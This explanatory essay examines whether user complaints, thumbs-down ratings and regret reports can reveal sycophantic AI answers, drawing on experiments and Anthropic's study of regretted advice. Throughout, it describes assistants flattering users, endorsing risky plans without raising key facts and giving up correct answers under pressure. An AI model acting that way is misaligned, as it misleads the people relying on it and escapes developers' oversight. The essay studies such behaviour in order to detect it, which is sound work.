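# User regret, pushback and complaints as signs of flattering AI answers

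## What is a flattering answer, and which user reactions might reveal it?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People use them for code and homework, and also for decisions about their own lives. Users asked for personal guidance in roughly 6% of the Claude conversations Anthropic sampled in March and April 2026, according to its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). One fault that matters a great deal in such conversations is sycophancy, researchers' term for an assistant agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

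Developers can look for flattery in the assistant's answers or in what users do after receiving them. Some users complain or click a thumbs-down button, and some come back later with bad news. These reactions are appealing evidence because they accumulate without anyone asking for them, and because users know things about their own lives that no reader of a transcript can know. But when flattery succeeds, users see nothing to complain about, so these reactions can miss it.

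### One conversation and a definition

In an invented example, Dana, an accounts clerk, writes one evening that she cannot face another week at work and means to resign tomorrow. She has two months of savings, no other job lined up and a vague idea of selling pottery. She thinks resigning is the right thing to do. The assistant agrees, congratulates her on her courage and offers to draft the resignation letter, but does not mention her savings. Anthropic uses almost the same example of sycophancy, in which an assistant endorses a plan to quit tomorrow with nothing lined up.

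Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions that a reply must meet to count as sycophantic. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. The reply shifts towards that cue. The shift also makes the reply less grounded in evidence, for instance because it drops a caveat or an alternative that belonged there. Dana's exchange meets all three, because she announces a view and the assistant endorses it without mentioning the two months of savings, which a sensible friend would have raised first.

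The choice of definition matters here because no sentence in that reply is false. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition says that a sycophantic model favors answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, likewise count only agreement with a false belief. Sycophancy defined this way can be measured against an answer key, but Dana's reply probably wouldn't count as sycophantic. The wider definition covers her case, but it requires someone to judge what a good reply would have included, and Li and colleagues have so far tried their rules on only 48 items.

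Warmth alone does not make an answer flattering. Suppose the assistant had told Dana that the job sounded exhausting, then asked how long her savings would last and whether she could look for work before resigning. That reply would have been kind and taken her distress seriously without setting aside any evidence. Still, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models for warmth also made them more sycophantic.

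Agreement alone does not make an answer flattering either. If Dana had a signed offer from a better employer, starting Monday, the assistant could correctly tell her that quitting was right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model echoes a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and as genuine when the claim is true. It compares the two only on questions that the model gets right when the prompt is neutral, so that ignorance is not mistaken for flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that praise and agreement can also occur separately. For example, an assistant could call Dana brave and still advise her to wait.

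### How training on approval can produce it

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers then adjust it in a stage called post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model first learns to imitate a set of good answers, then goes through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and the low-scoring kinds less likely.

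Some of those scores come from human approval. Raters pick which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers. So if raters pick an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer about 0.2 higher.

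Shapira and colleagues work out how such a gap changes a model's answers during training. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model would agree with Dana one time in five. With a gap of 0.2 and a $\beta$ of 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The assistant now agrees about two times in five, twice as often as before, because of a preference that would be hard to spot in any single comparison.

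Real reward models have such gaps, but only on some questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions accompanied by a user's wrong belief or unfounded challenge, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On most of the others, the correcting answers scored higher, and selecting for high scores there made a model less sycophantic. Reward models might also favour agreement on questions like Dana's, because a rater has no answer key to check, but these experiments did not cover such questions.

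The same researchers conjecture that the bias grows when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people favour answers that match what they already believe. Thumbs buttons create this situation, since Dana rates the advice Dana asked for. OpenAI named a new reward signal built from thumbs data as a likely contributor to the over-agreeable GPT‑4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Developers now also train on data generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but human feedback remains central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

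Approval is probably not the only source of flattery. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 saved versions of open models, from base model to final release, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt. Dropping an answer merely because the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. In Dana's case, the first behaviour is going along with the view in her opening message, and the second would be advising her to wait, then giving in when she protests.

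### Four reactions

Dana's quickest way to respond to the congratulatory reply would be to press thumbs-down and type a reason, perhaps that the assistant never asked about money. On claude.ai, the button is under every response, and pressing it shares the conversation with Anthropic.

She could also change the subject and ask for a soup recipe. Perhaps the assistant's easy agreement convinced her that it had nothing to offer, or perhaps she had what she came for and moved on. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) describe *TRACE*, an Amazon system that searches logs for failures, and list a drift in meaning among the signs of dissatisfaction. But Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Fluent Responses* that people also change topic naturally.

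Or she could write back, "you just agree with everything." This is a complaint about over-agreement, the only one of the four reactions in which the user names the fault. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected Reddit posts, including one with the lightly paraphrased complaint that "ChatGPT 5 agrees with everything." That user was writing to other people on a public forum, which a developer's conversation logs do not cover. A complaint about over-agreement also differs from ordinary pushback, which is any objection to what the assistant has just said. If the assistant had told Dana to wait and she had replied that it did not understand her life, she would have been pushing back against an honest answer.

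Regret reports are the slowest reaction to arrive. Six weeks later, Dana returns to say that she quit as suggested, the pottery has not sold and she cannot pay the rent. Sharma and colleagues found real messages like hers from people who had sent a partner or relative something Claude drafted; one of the phrases was "I should have listened to my own intuition." Unlike the other reactions, a regret report shows how things turned out, but it is weak evidence about any single answer because sound advice sometimes ends badly and reckless advice sometimes works out.

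### Explicit and implicit, reactions and answers

The thumbs-down with its reason is explicit feedback, a rating or comment that the user deliberately submits. The other reactions are implicit feedback, which means that someone has to infer a judgement from ordinary messages or behaviour. "You just agree with everything" counts as implicit, even though it states a judgement directly, because Dana typed it into the conversation and the developer learns of it only by searching the logs.

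Studies differ on which user feedback counts as explicit and which as implicit. *Feedback by Design* (2026) counts corrections as explicit. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat a correction typed into the chat as implicit, along with rephrased requests and requests for clarification. Zhao and colleagues count abandoning a session as explicit. Figures for "implicit feedback" from two studies may therefore cover different behaviors.

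All of these signals depend on the user. The alternative is a response classifier, a model that reads and judges the assistant's answers. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. A classifier like this could flag Dana's conversation the same evening, even if she never noticed anything wrong. But the classifier was itself a Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may miscategorise conversations. It also reads only the transcript, so it can't take into account that Dana's pottery later failed to sell.

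There is some evidence that users notice faults that models miss when reading the same answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model revise faulty answers twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault, then asked a strong model which revision was better. On answers the researchers had deliberately corrupted, this judge failed to prefer the fixed version 45% of the time when the larger of two models had done the revising. On real conversations it failed 66% of the time, though that figure is less certain because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a revision had worked. The study did not measure flattery, but one of its four kinds of corruption, silently removing a crucial detail, is close to what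 went wrong in Dana's reply.

### Judging a signal

A made-up example shows how base rate, precision and recall help describe how good a detector is. Take 10,000 guidance conversations and suppose that Anthropic's 9% figure holds, so that 900 contain a sycophantic reply. That 9% is the base rate, the share of all conversations that contain one. Now suppose the detector flags 200 conversations because of how the user reacted, and 60 of those really do contain a sycophantic reply. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of real cases that get flagged, here 60 out of 900, or just under 7%. Precision means little without the base rate, because flagging conversations at random would give a precision of about 9%. This imaginary detector is therefore about three times as precise as random flagging, but it misses 14 of every 15 sycophantic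 replies.

The fourth term is detection delay, the time between a change in the assistant's behaviour and the point where a signal reliably shows it. If an update makes flattery twice as common, thumbs-downs could in principle start rising that day, but regret reports cannot rise until people's plans have had time to fail. Any rare signal is slow, because a developer needs enough instances to tell a real rise from ordinary fluctuation.

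The missed cases are the serious problem because they are not a random sample. All four reactions can reveal flattery only if the user has noticed something, and flattery works best on people who haven't. Dana presses thumbs-down only if the reply strikes her as poor. In one small study, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), half of the 24 participants noticed no difference between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated the sycophantic model higher on quality and trust. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that an assistant flatters less or that it flatters more effectively. Regret reports partly avoid this problem, because a bad outcome can alert a user who missed the flattery at first. But Dana still has to trace her trouble back to the advice, and she may well blame the pottery market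 instead.

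## Do people notice when an assistant is flattering them?

Several research teams have put people in roughly Dana's position. They instructed a chatbot to flatter, let people talk to it without telling them about the instruction, and then asked what they thought of it. In most of these experiments, people rated the flattering bot as highly as the alternative, or higher. People easily spot flattery when someone hands them a transcript and asks about it, but in the middle of a conversation nobody is asking them to look for it.

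### Two chatbots, one of them flattering

*Invisible Saboteurs*, by Jessica Bo and colleagues at the University of Toronto, most directly tested whether people notice sycophancy. The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes trying to fix each of two short programs, both with four planted mistakes. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and nobody told them that the bots differed. Both bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received the misconceptions that a separate model had detected in the student's question. The researchers instructed the highly sycophantic bot to go along with those misconceptions, while the other bot had no such instruction and generally corrected them.

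With the less sycophantic bot, students closed on average 49% of the gap between the broken program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic bot they closed 5%, too little to distinguish from no progress. Yet they did not rate the two bots significantly differently on helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. When interviewers asked the students to contrast the bots, seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one bot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. Five noticed some other difference, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none.

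The students rated their own progress higher with the less sycophantic bot, so they noticed the consequences, but some blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the work had gone worse because their questions were uninformed, and another believed the bot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it an open-ended question. People who blame themselves for a bad result have no reason to press thumbs-down.

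Twenty-four students from one university are a small sample, and novices are probably worse than experts at catching a bot that endorses their mistakes. But in one way the experiment made flattery easier to notice than it would be for Dana, who has only one assistant and nothing to compare it with. Each student used both bots back to back, and an interviewer then asked them to compare the two.

### How people rate a bot that agrees with them

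A user who doesn't notice the flattery might still rate the answer poorly for some other reason, but the larger experiments suggest otherwise. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 widely used models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

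They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the Reddit consensus. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a bot that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. Those the bot endorsed in the live chat also trusted it more, were more inclined to use it again, felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

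Participants often described the endorsing bots as "objective," "fair" or "honest." According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), they described both kinds of bot as objective. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a similar pattern in three experiments on political topics, where people tended to see the sycophantic bots as unbiased and the disagreeing bots as highly biased. In the first experiment, 1,083 participants discussed gun control.

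Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval in their experiments, so some of the gap in ratings could come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often read those as endorsements too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead compared an agreeing bot with an impartial one that offered several perspectives and had the same instructions on tone. Given a choice of styles, a majority of participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, so agreement seems to have some appeal of its own.

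### Would users notice if an assistant became more flattering?

Developers mostly want to know whether an update has made things worse, so the relevant comparison is with the assistant people already use. The evidence on this comparison conflicts. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, built four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions.

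On a five-point scale, participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the unmodified one. But the researchers found no significant difference in respect, trust or satisfaction between the unmodified version and either sycophantic one. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed each bot to accept a wrong answer, the unmodified version ended up correct on about 60% of questions and the strongly sycophantic one on about 9%. An update could apparently make an assistant much more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure without lowering its ratings.

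That conclusion needs some caution. Each version had only about 50 raters, and the reported differences have margins of error of roughly a quarter of a point either way, so the researchers could have missed a modest drop. The accuracy test also used factual questions, whereas the participants were discussing opinions and had fewer plain errors to catch.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had many more participants and did find a drop. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included forecasting the stock market, splitting money with another person and choosing investments. They said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making their choice. The ordinary model was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported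 the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic model was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

The two studies are compatible if extra flattery lowers approval of an assistant by too little to detect with 200 people. The setting may also matter, because someone choosing an investment wants information and has more reason to be annoyed by a bot that only agrees. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already provide about as much validation as people like. If so, developers might be able to tell from ratings that an update flatters users more than they like, but not that the model was already flattering them.

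### Did flattery change what people decided?

Conlon and Schwardmann also measured whether the advice pushed people further in the direction they were already leaning. For each task, they compared the average choice of people who had leaned one way with that of people who had leaned the other. If flattery entrenches people, chatting should widen the gap between the two groups. They surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82% predicted that the gap would widen.

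Chatting with the ordinary model narrowed the gap between choices by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. This is most likely because even a model that favours the user's side gives them facts and counterarguments they had not considered. After people chatted with the more sycophantic model, their choices were about as far apart as with no chat.

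Regret reports may miss many flattered users, because these users may decide no worse than they would have done alone. They missed out on better advice, but nothing in their lives shows them that. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI, so they don't show whether people who received an endorsement ended up worse off than people who talked to nobody. Splitting money with a stranger in an experiment is also very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister, and flattery may do more damage where feelings run high.

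A randomised trial offers some evidence on career decisions like Dana's. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) analysed 17,930 conversation turns from the trial, in which people reflected on their career plans with a GPT-4o agent. The agent was instructed not to flatter, but it praised participants in half of its turns. The praise was not linked to any outcome in the trial, whereas the people the agent pressed hardest to make a decision ended up the most doubtful about their careers. Because the researchers did not vary the praise at random, they cannot rule out that it did harm. Still, user regret might never have revealed this agent's flattery to its developer.

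### Why people spot flattery when someone asks about it

The experiments in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* seem to contradict all this. In one, 291 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else. The researchers had instructed the bot either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. Readers then scored statements about the bot, such as "Showed excessive flattery" and "Questioned A's assumptions," where A was the user. They rated the flattering bots far more sycophantic, with an effect size of $d = 2.32$, meaning that the group averages differed by 2.32 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen reader of a flattering bot would rate it more sycophantic than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging bot would rate theirs about 95% of the time ($\Phi(2.32/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.95$, where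 $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution).

Part of the explanation is how the question was asked. These readers saw the words "excessive flattery", whereas the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* heard an open question about how the bots compared. When the interviewers asked about overly agreeable behaviour in the chatbots they used in everyday life, twelve students described examples, although most of them had missed the flattery in the study an hour earlier.

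The flattery was also much easier to see in the transcripts. In a study of 224 people, Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) separately varied whether a bot shifted its opinion towards the participant's and whether its manner was friendly. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, a bot that paid compliments while changing its stance came across as less genuine. When the bot kept a neutral tone, participants were much less likely to notice the shift, and many found the bot more authentic. The students' sycophantic bot was closer to the neutral one, because the researchers had tried to make it differ from its twin only when a student held a misconception, whereas the bots in the transcripts were instructed to gush or argue. Dana's reply contains both obvious and subtle flattery, so she might well notice that it congratulates her on her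 courage but not that it leaves out her savings.

People may find flattery harder to notice in their own conversations. To check their two bots, Bo and colleagues had an outside expert compare the answers each gave to questions containing misconceptions. The expert judged the sycophantic bot more validating 77% of the time and the other bot more validating 3% of the time. Only seven of the 24 students who used the same bots noticed such a difference. The expert knew the subject, saw the answers side by side and had no program to fix, while one student said that being so absorbed in the task made the bots seem identical.

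Reading a reply instead of chatting does not seem to be enough by itself for people to notice flattery. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, 1,605 people read replies about a dispute they imagined themselves in, and they rated the flattering reply higher. Whether the flattery is aimed at the reader probably matters more. These comparisons are across studies that differ in several ways at once, so separating the effects would require an experiment that changed the question, the obviousness of the flattery and the point of view one at a time.

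People can also recognise flattery without objecting to it. Readers in the scale experiments thought better of bots that seemed excited by the conversation and worse of bots that seemed eager to ingratiate themselves. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed, although that is the kind of flattery that could cost Dana her rent. Complaints may therefore be a better sign of an irritating manner than of bad advice.

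### Awareness and influence can come apart

People who notice flattery may still be influenced by it, so a user could complain that an assistant agrees with everything and take its advice anyway. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested the effect of warnings on 2,610 participants who discussed a relationship conflict with a sycophantic bot. Telling people that the bot was sycophantic made them trust it less and think it less objective, but it did not meaningfully change how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

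In *AI Watchdog* (2026), about 150 participants talked to a bot that used manipulative tactics, which they could flag during the conversation. One intervention during the conversation made participants comply with the bot less often, but did not measurably increase how often they flagged its tactics or how aware they said they were of the manipulation. The study was not specifically about flattery, but its result suggests that counting flags is not a reliable way to count the people affected.

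Participants in the same experiment who trusted AI more reported less awareness ($r = -0.33$) and complied more ($r = 0.22$). The researchers measured trust after the conversation, so the conversation may have affected it. But Cheng and colleagues found something similar in one of their experiments, where flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. The users most influenced by flattery may well be the least likely to report it.

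### What share of flattered users would react?

None of these experiments measured how often ordinary users press thumbs-down, complain or leave after a flattering answer, so any estimate of that rate is partly a guess. To react soon after the reply, a user has to notice the flattery, mind it and bother to act.

The best available estimate of how often people notice flattery is 29%, from seven of 24 students. Given the small sample alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. It would be lower when the assistant quietly agrees and users have no second bot for comparison, and higher when the praise is gushing. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users trade ways of detecting flattery, but people who post about it have already noticed it, so their posts don't show how common noticing is.

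No experiment measures what share of the people who notice flattery mind it, or what share of those who mind do something a developer can see. Since a majority of people preferred the sycophantic style when they had a choice, this estimate assumes that half of those who notice mind, and that one in ten of those who mind act visibly. The share who react is then $0.29 \times 0.5 \times 0.1$, or about 1.5%. If a third to two-thirds mind and between one in 20 and one in four act, the share ranges from about 0.25% to 8%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the two assumed shares.

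In the earlier made-up example, 900 of 10,000 guidance conversations contained a flattering reply. At 1.5%, about 13 of those 900 users would react, with a range of 2 to about 73. The estimate leaves out regret reports, which can come from people who noticed nothing at the time.

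## How often do users return to say that advice went wrong?

Sharma and colleagues looked for regret in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer site during one week of December 2025. In about 270 of them (0.018%), a user had acted on Claude's guidance and then expressed regret, resentment or a sense that the action did not reflect their own judgement. Many more people probably regretted following Claude's advice, because the researchers could see regret only when a user typed it into the same conversation.

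### What the researchers counted

The study covers what the researchers call situational disempowerment, which is broader than flattery. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. In its summary, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give that person wrong ideas about which other roles would suit them, or lead them to put titles and pay ahead of creative fulfilment, which they care about more. It might also draft a cover letter that plays up qualifications they are unsure of, which they then send unchanged.

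Flattery is one way advice can go wrong. In conversations that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed what the user already suspected.

A transcript rarely shows what people value or what they do after the conversation, so the researchers mostly measured each conversation's potential to lead to these harms. Claude models rated that potential from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential to distort actions in about one in 6,000. When the rating was moderate or severe, a model then looked for explicit evidence that the harm had occurred, using a separate test for each kind of harm.

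| Harm | Evidence required in the transcript | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against one's values | The user acted because of Claude, and expresses regret, resentment or recognition that the action did not reflect their judgement | 0.018% (95% interval 0.016–0.021%) |
| Adopting false beliefs | The belief is false, and the user says that they now hold it more firmly, have acted on it or regret believing it | 0.048% (0.045–0.052%) |
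| Adopting someone else's values | The user took on a value from Claude, and later regrets or disowns it | None found |

The 0.048% is therefore not a regret rate, because it could include a user who thanked Claude for showing them the truth. The 0.018% is close to one, but it does not exactly measure regret about flattering advice. It can include people who regret depending on Claude too much, or who regret sending a message that Claude wrote without flattering anyone. It excludes people who weighed the advice, made their own choice and were unlucky. Dana had already decided to resign when she asked, so even if she wrote back that she could not pay her rent, the model might have classified the decision as her own.

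Signs of actual harm were most common in conversations about personal topics. They appeared in roughly 0.6% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about the same share of those about society and culture. The rate was below about 0.1% in most other areas and lowest in software development, which accounted for some 40% of all conversations.

### People who regretted it and people who still believed

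To avoid reading private chats, the researchers had software group similar cases and summarise each group. One group of about 50 contained the people already mentioned who had sent love interests or relatives messages that Claude drafted. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me." Some had damaged the relationship, and others found the recipient had blocked them.

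Another group of about 50 people had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, for instance that intelligence agencies were watching them or that someone was secretly in love with them. They told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes." Some had ended relationships, lost money or put themselves at legal risk, yet most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret.

Part of this contrast comes from how the groups were defined. The first group excluded anyone who sent a Claude-drafted message and stood by it, however badly things turned out, so the study does not show that people who act on bad advice usually regret it. The second group is more informative because it could include people with or without regret, and most had none.

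How quickly users see the results of advice may explain some of the remaining difference. Someone who texts a former partner may get an angry reply within minutes from a person outside the conversation with Claude. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spies gets no such reply and can take each odd noise as further proof. Dana's case falls in between, because an unpaid rent bill is hard to ignore but does not prove that the advice was bad.

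### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also applied their classifiers to 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm scored above that baseline, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions, and so did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or had taken on values they later disowned, scored substantially below it.

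The low scores add little independent evidence, because the definitions of those two categories required regret or something close to it. The researchers analysed each conversation up to the rated message, so the user had generally expressed the regret before clicking the button. The high scores are more informative, and suggest that users often like potentially harmful conversations and that people who have been persuaded of something false continue to like them.

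This evidence has weaknesses too. Users choose which conversations to rate, and may pick ones that went unusually well or badly. The researchers also could not see how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. But they found the same pattern in every topic area, so it is not merely a result of people rating personal conversations higher than coding help.

In one test, user approval of harmful answers did not translate directly into a reward for them in training. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful answers, then selected among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of harmful replies. The reward model therefore favoured such replies less than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them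 either.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used rated conversations to look for changes over a year. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm grew, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs rose to about 1% of rated conversations by August, then fell partway back. Regretted actions were rarer and rose gradually.

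The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But a worse model should cause a sudden jump, and this increase took several months. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any particular model.

People also brought more personal problems to Claude, at least in the rated sample. This may explain part of the increase but not all of it, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may also have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. The researchers consider it unlikely that users' lives had simply become harder.

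The harmful share could even rise because Claude got better at other things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are harmful and 300 are complaints about broken code. If a better model cuts the coding complaints to 100, the total falls to 800 and the harmful share rises from 5% to 6.25%, although nobody has received worse advice. Software's share of the rated conversations did decline during the year.

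Over the same period, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. A developer who tracked only the average rating would have seen steady improvement and no reason to investigate.

### Why the true rates are probably higher

Sharma and colleagues describe their figures for actual harm as likely lower bounds, partly because they examined each conversation in isolation. To identify regretted actions, they had a model judge whether the user had acted because of something the AI said or did "in this conversation". If Dana returned after six weeks and reopened the original chat, that conversation would contain both the congratulations and her regret. If she opened a new chat, as many people would, it would contain only her description of a resignation that had already happened, and the model would probably not count her.

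To link a user's complaint to the original advice, the developer would still need to have the earlier chat. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a time, so the advice may be gone by the time a slow failure becomes apparent. Rated conversations are kept longest, and they come from users who had a reason to rate them.

The filtering also removed relevant cases. To save computing costs, the researchers first had a smaller model discard 93% of the conversations as irrelevant. In a test, it wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for harm. The researchers then looked for regret only in conversations where the potential for harm was at least moderate. Their rating guide puts occasional sycophancy about beliefs under "mild", so they would not have counted someone who regretted acting on one mildly flattering answer.

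The largest group of missing cases is probably people who never write back. Some realise that the advice was bad but see no point in telling a chatbot, and others never connect their trouble with the advice. False alarms, however, inflate the count, and the researchers checked their classifiers for actual harm on only a handful of examples, so "lower bound" is a reasonable judgement but not a certainty.

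Few flattered users appear to report regret in the same conversation. Anthropic later found that 6% of conversations sought guidance and that 9% of those were sycophantic. At those rates, the 1.5 million conversations would include about 8,100 with flattering guidance. If that guidance had caused all 270 regretted actions, about 3.3% of the 8,100 conversations would contain a regret report. The real share is probably smaller, since some of the 270 had nothing to do with flattery. This is only a rough estimate, because the samples were collected about three months apart and came from different mixes of models.

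### From bad advice to a regret report

An invented example shows how so much bad advice can leave so few reports. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 pieces of bad, flattering advice.

- Users follow 60% of it, which is 6,000 pieces.
- Half of those visibly fail, which leaves 3,000.
- In 20% of the failures the user blames the advice, which leaves 600.
- In 10% of those cases the user goes back and says so, which leaves 60 reports.

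Written as one product, this is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 60.$$

The developer hears about 0.6% of the bad advice, or one report for every 50 visible failures. No single step has to be extreme to produce this result. Even if every user who blamed the advice wrote in, the developer would hear about only 6% of the bad advice.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If users follow 75% of the advice, 30% of it visibly fails, 10% of those users blame the advice and 5% of those report it, about 11 reports arrive for every 10,000 pieces of advice. If the last three rates are instead 70%, 40% and 20%, 420 arrive. Researchers have measured only the first of the four rates well. The only evidence on blame is a hint from the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* who blamed their own questions for their poor results.

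A fall in regret reports is as ambiguous as a fall in complaints. Suppose an update halves the amount of bad advice, and reports fall from 60 to 30. Reports would also fall to 30 if the advice stayed just as bad but users felt so well supported that the share who blamed it halved to 10%. Flattery may well have this second effect, because an assistant that praised someone's judgement and courage is not an obvious thing to blame when the plan fails.

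The earlier estimate that about 1.5% of flattered users would react soon after the reply left out those who return later to report regret. At the funnel's rate of 0.6%, they would add about five people to the 13 expected from 900 flattered users, assuming that every flattering reply contained bad advice.

### Asking people later

Developers can contact users instead of waiting for them to return. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is feasible. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, recruited 2,302 UK residents in July 2025. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, offering at least £18 an hour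 for taking part, and about 95% responded.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The rate stayed above 60% even when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following some suggestion, so part of the 75.6% may reflect how readily people say yes to such a question. The researchers warn that participants may misremember or give the answer they think is expected.

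The researchers also asked whether following the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, but the gap was just as large among people who had talked about hobbies. On a combined measure of wellbeing, people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off than the hobby group straight after the chat and no different at the follow-up. These averages show no sign of widespread regret.

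The study also shows little about what happens after bad advice, because a separate model screened every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. Without this screening, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The study therefore supports the funnel's first step, that people act on what an assistant tells them, but it cannot show how often flattering advice fails.

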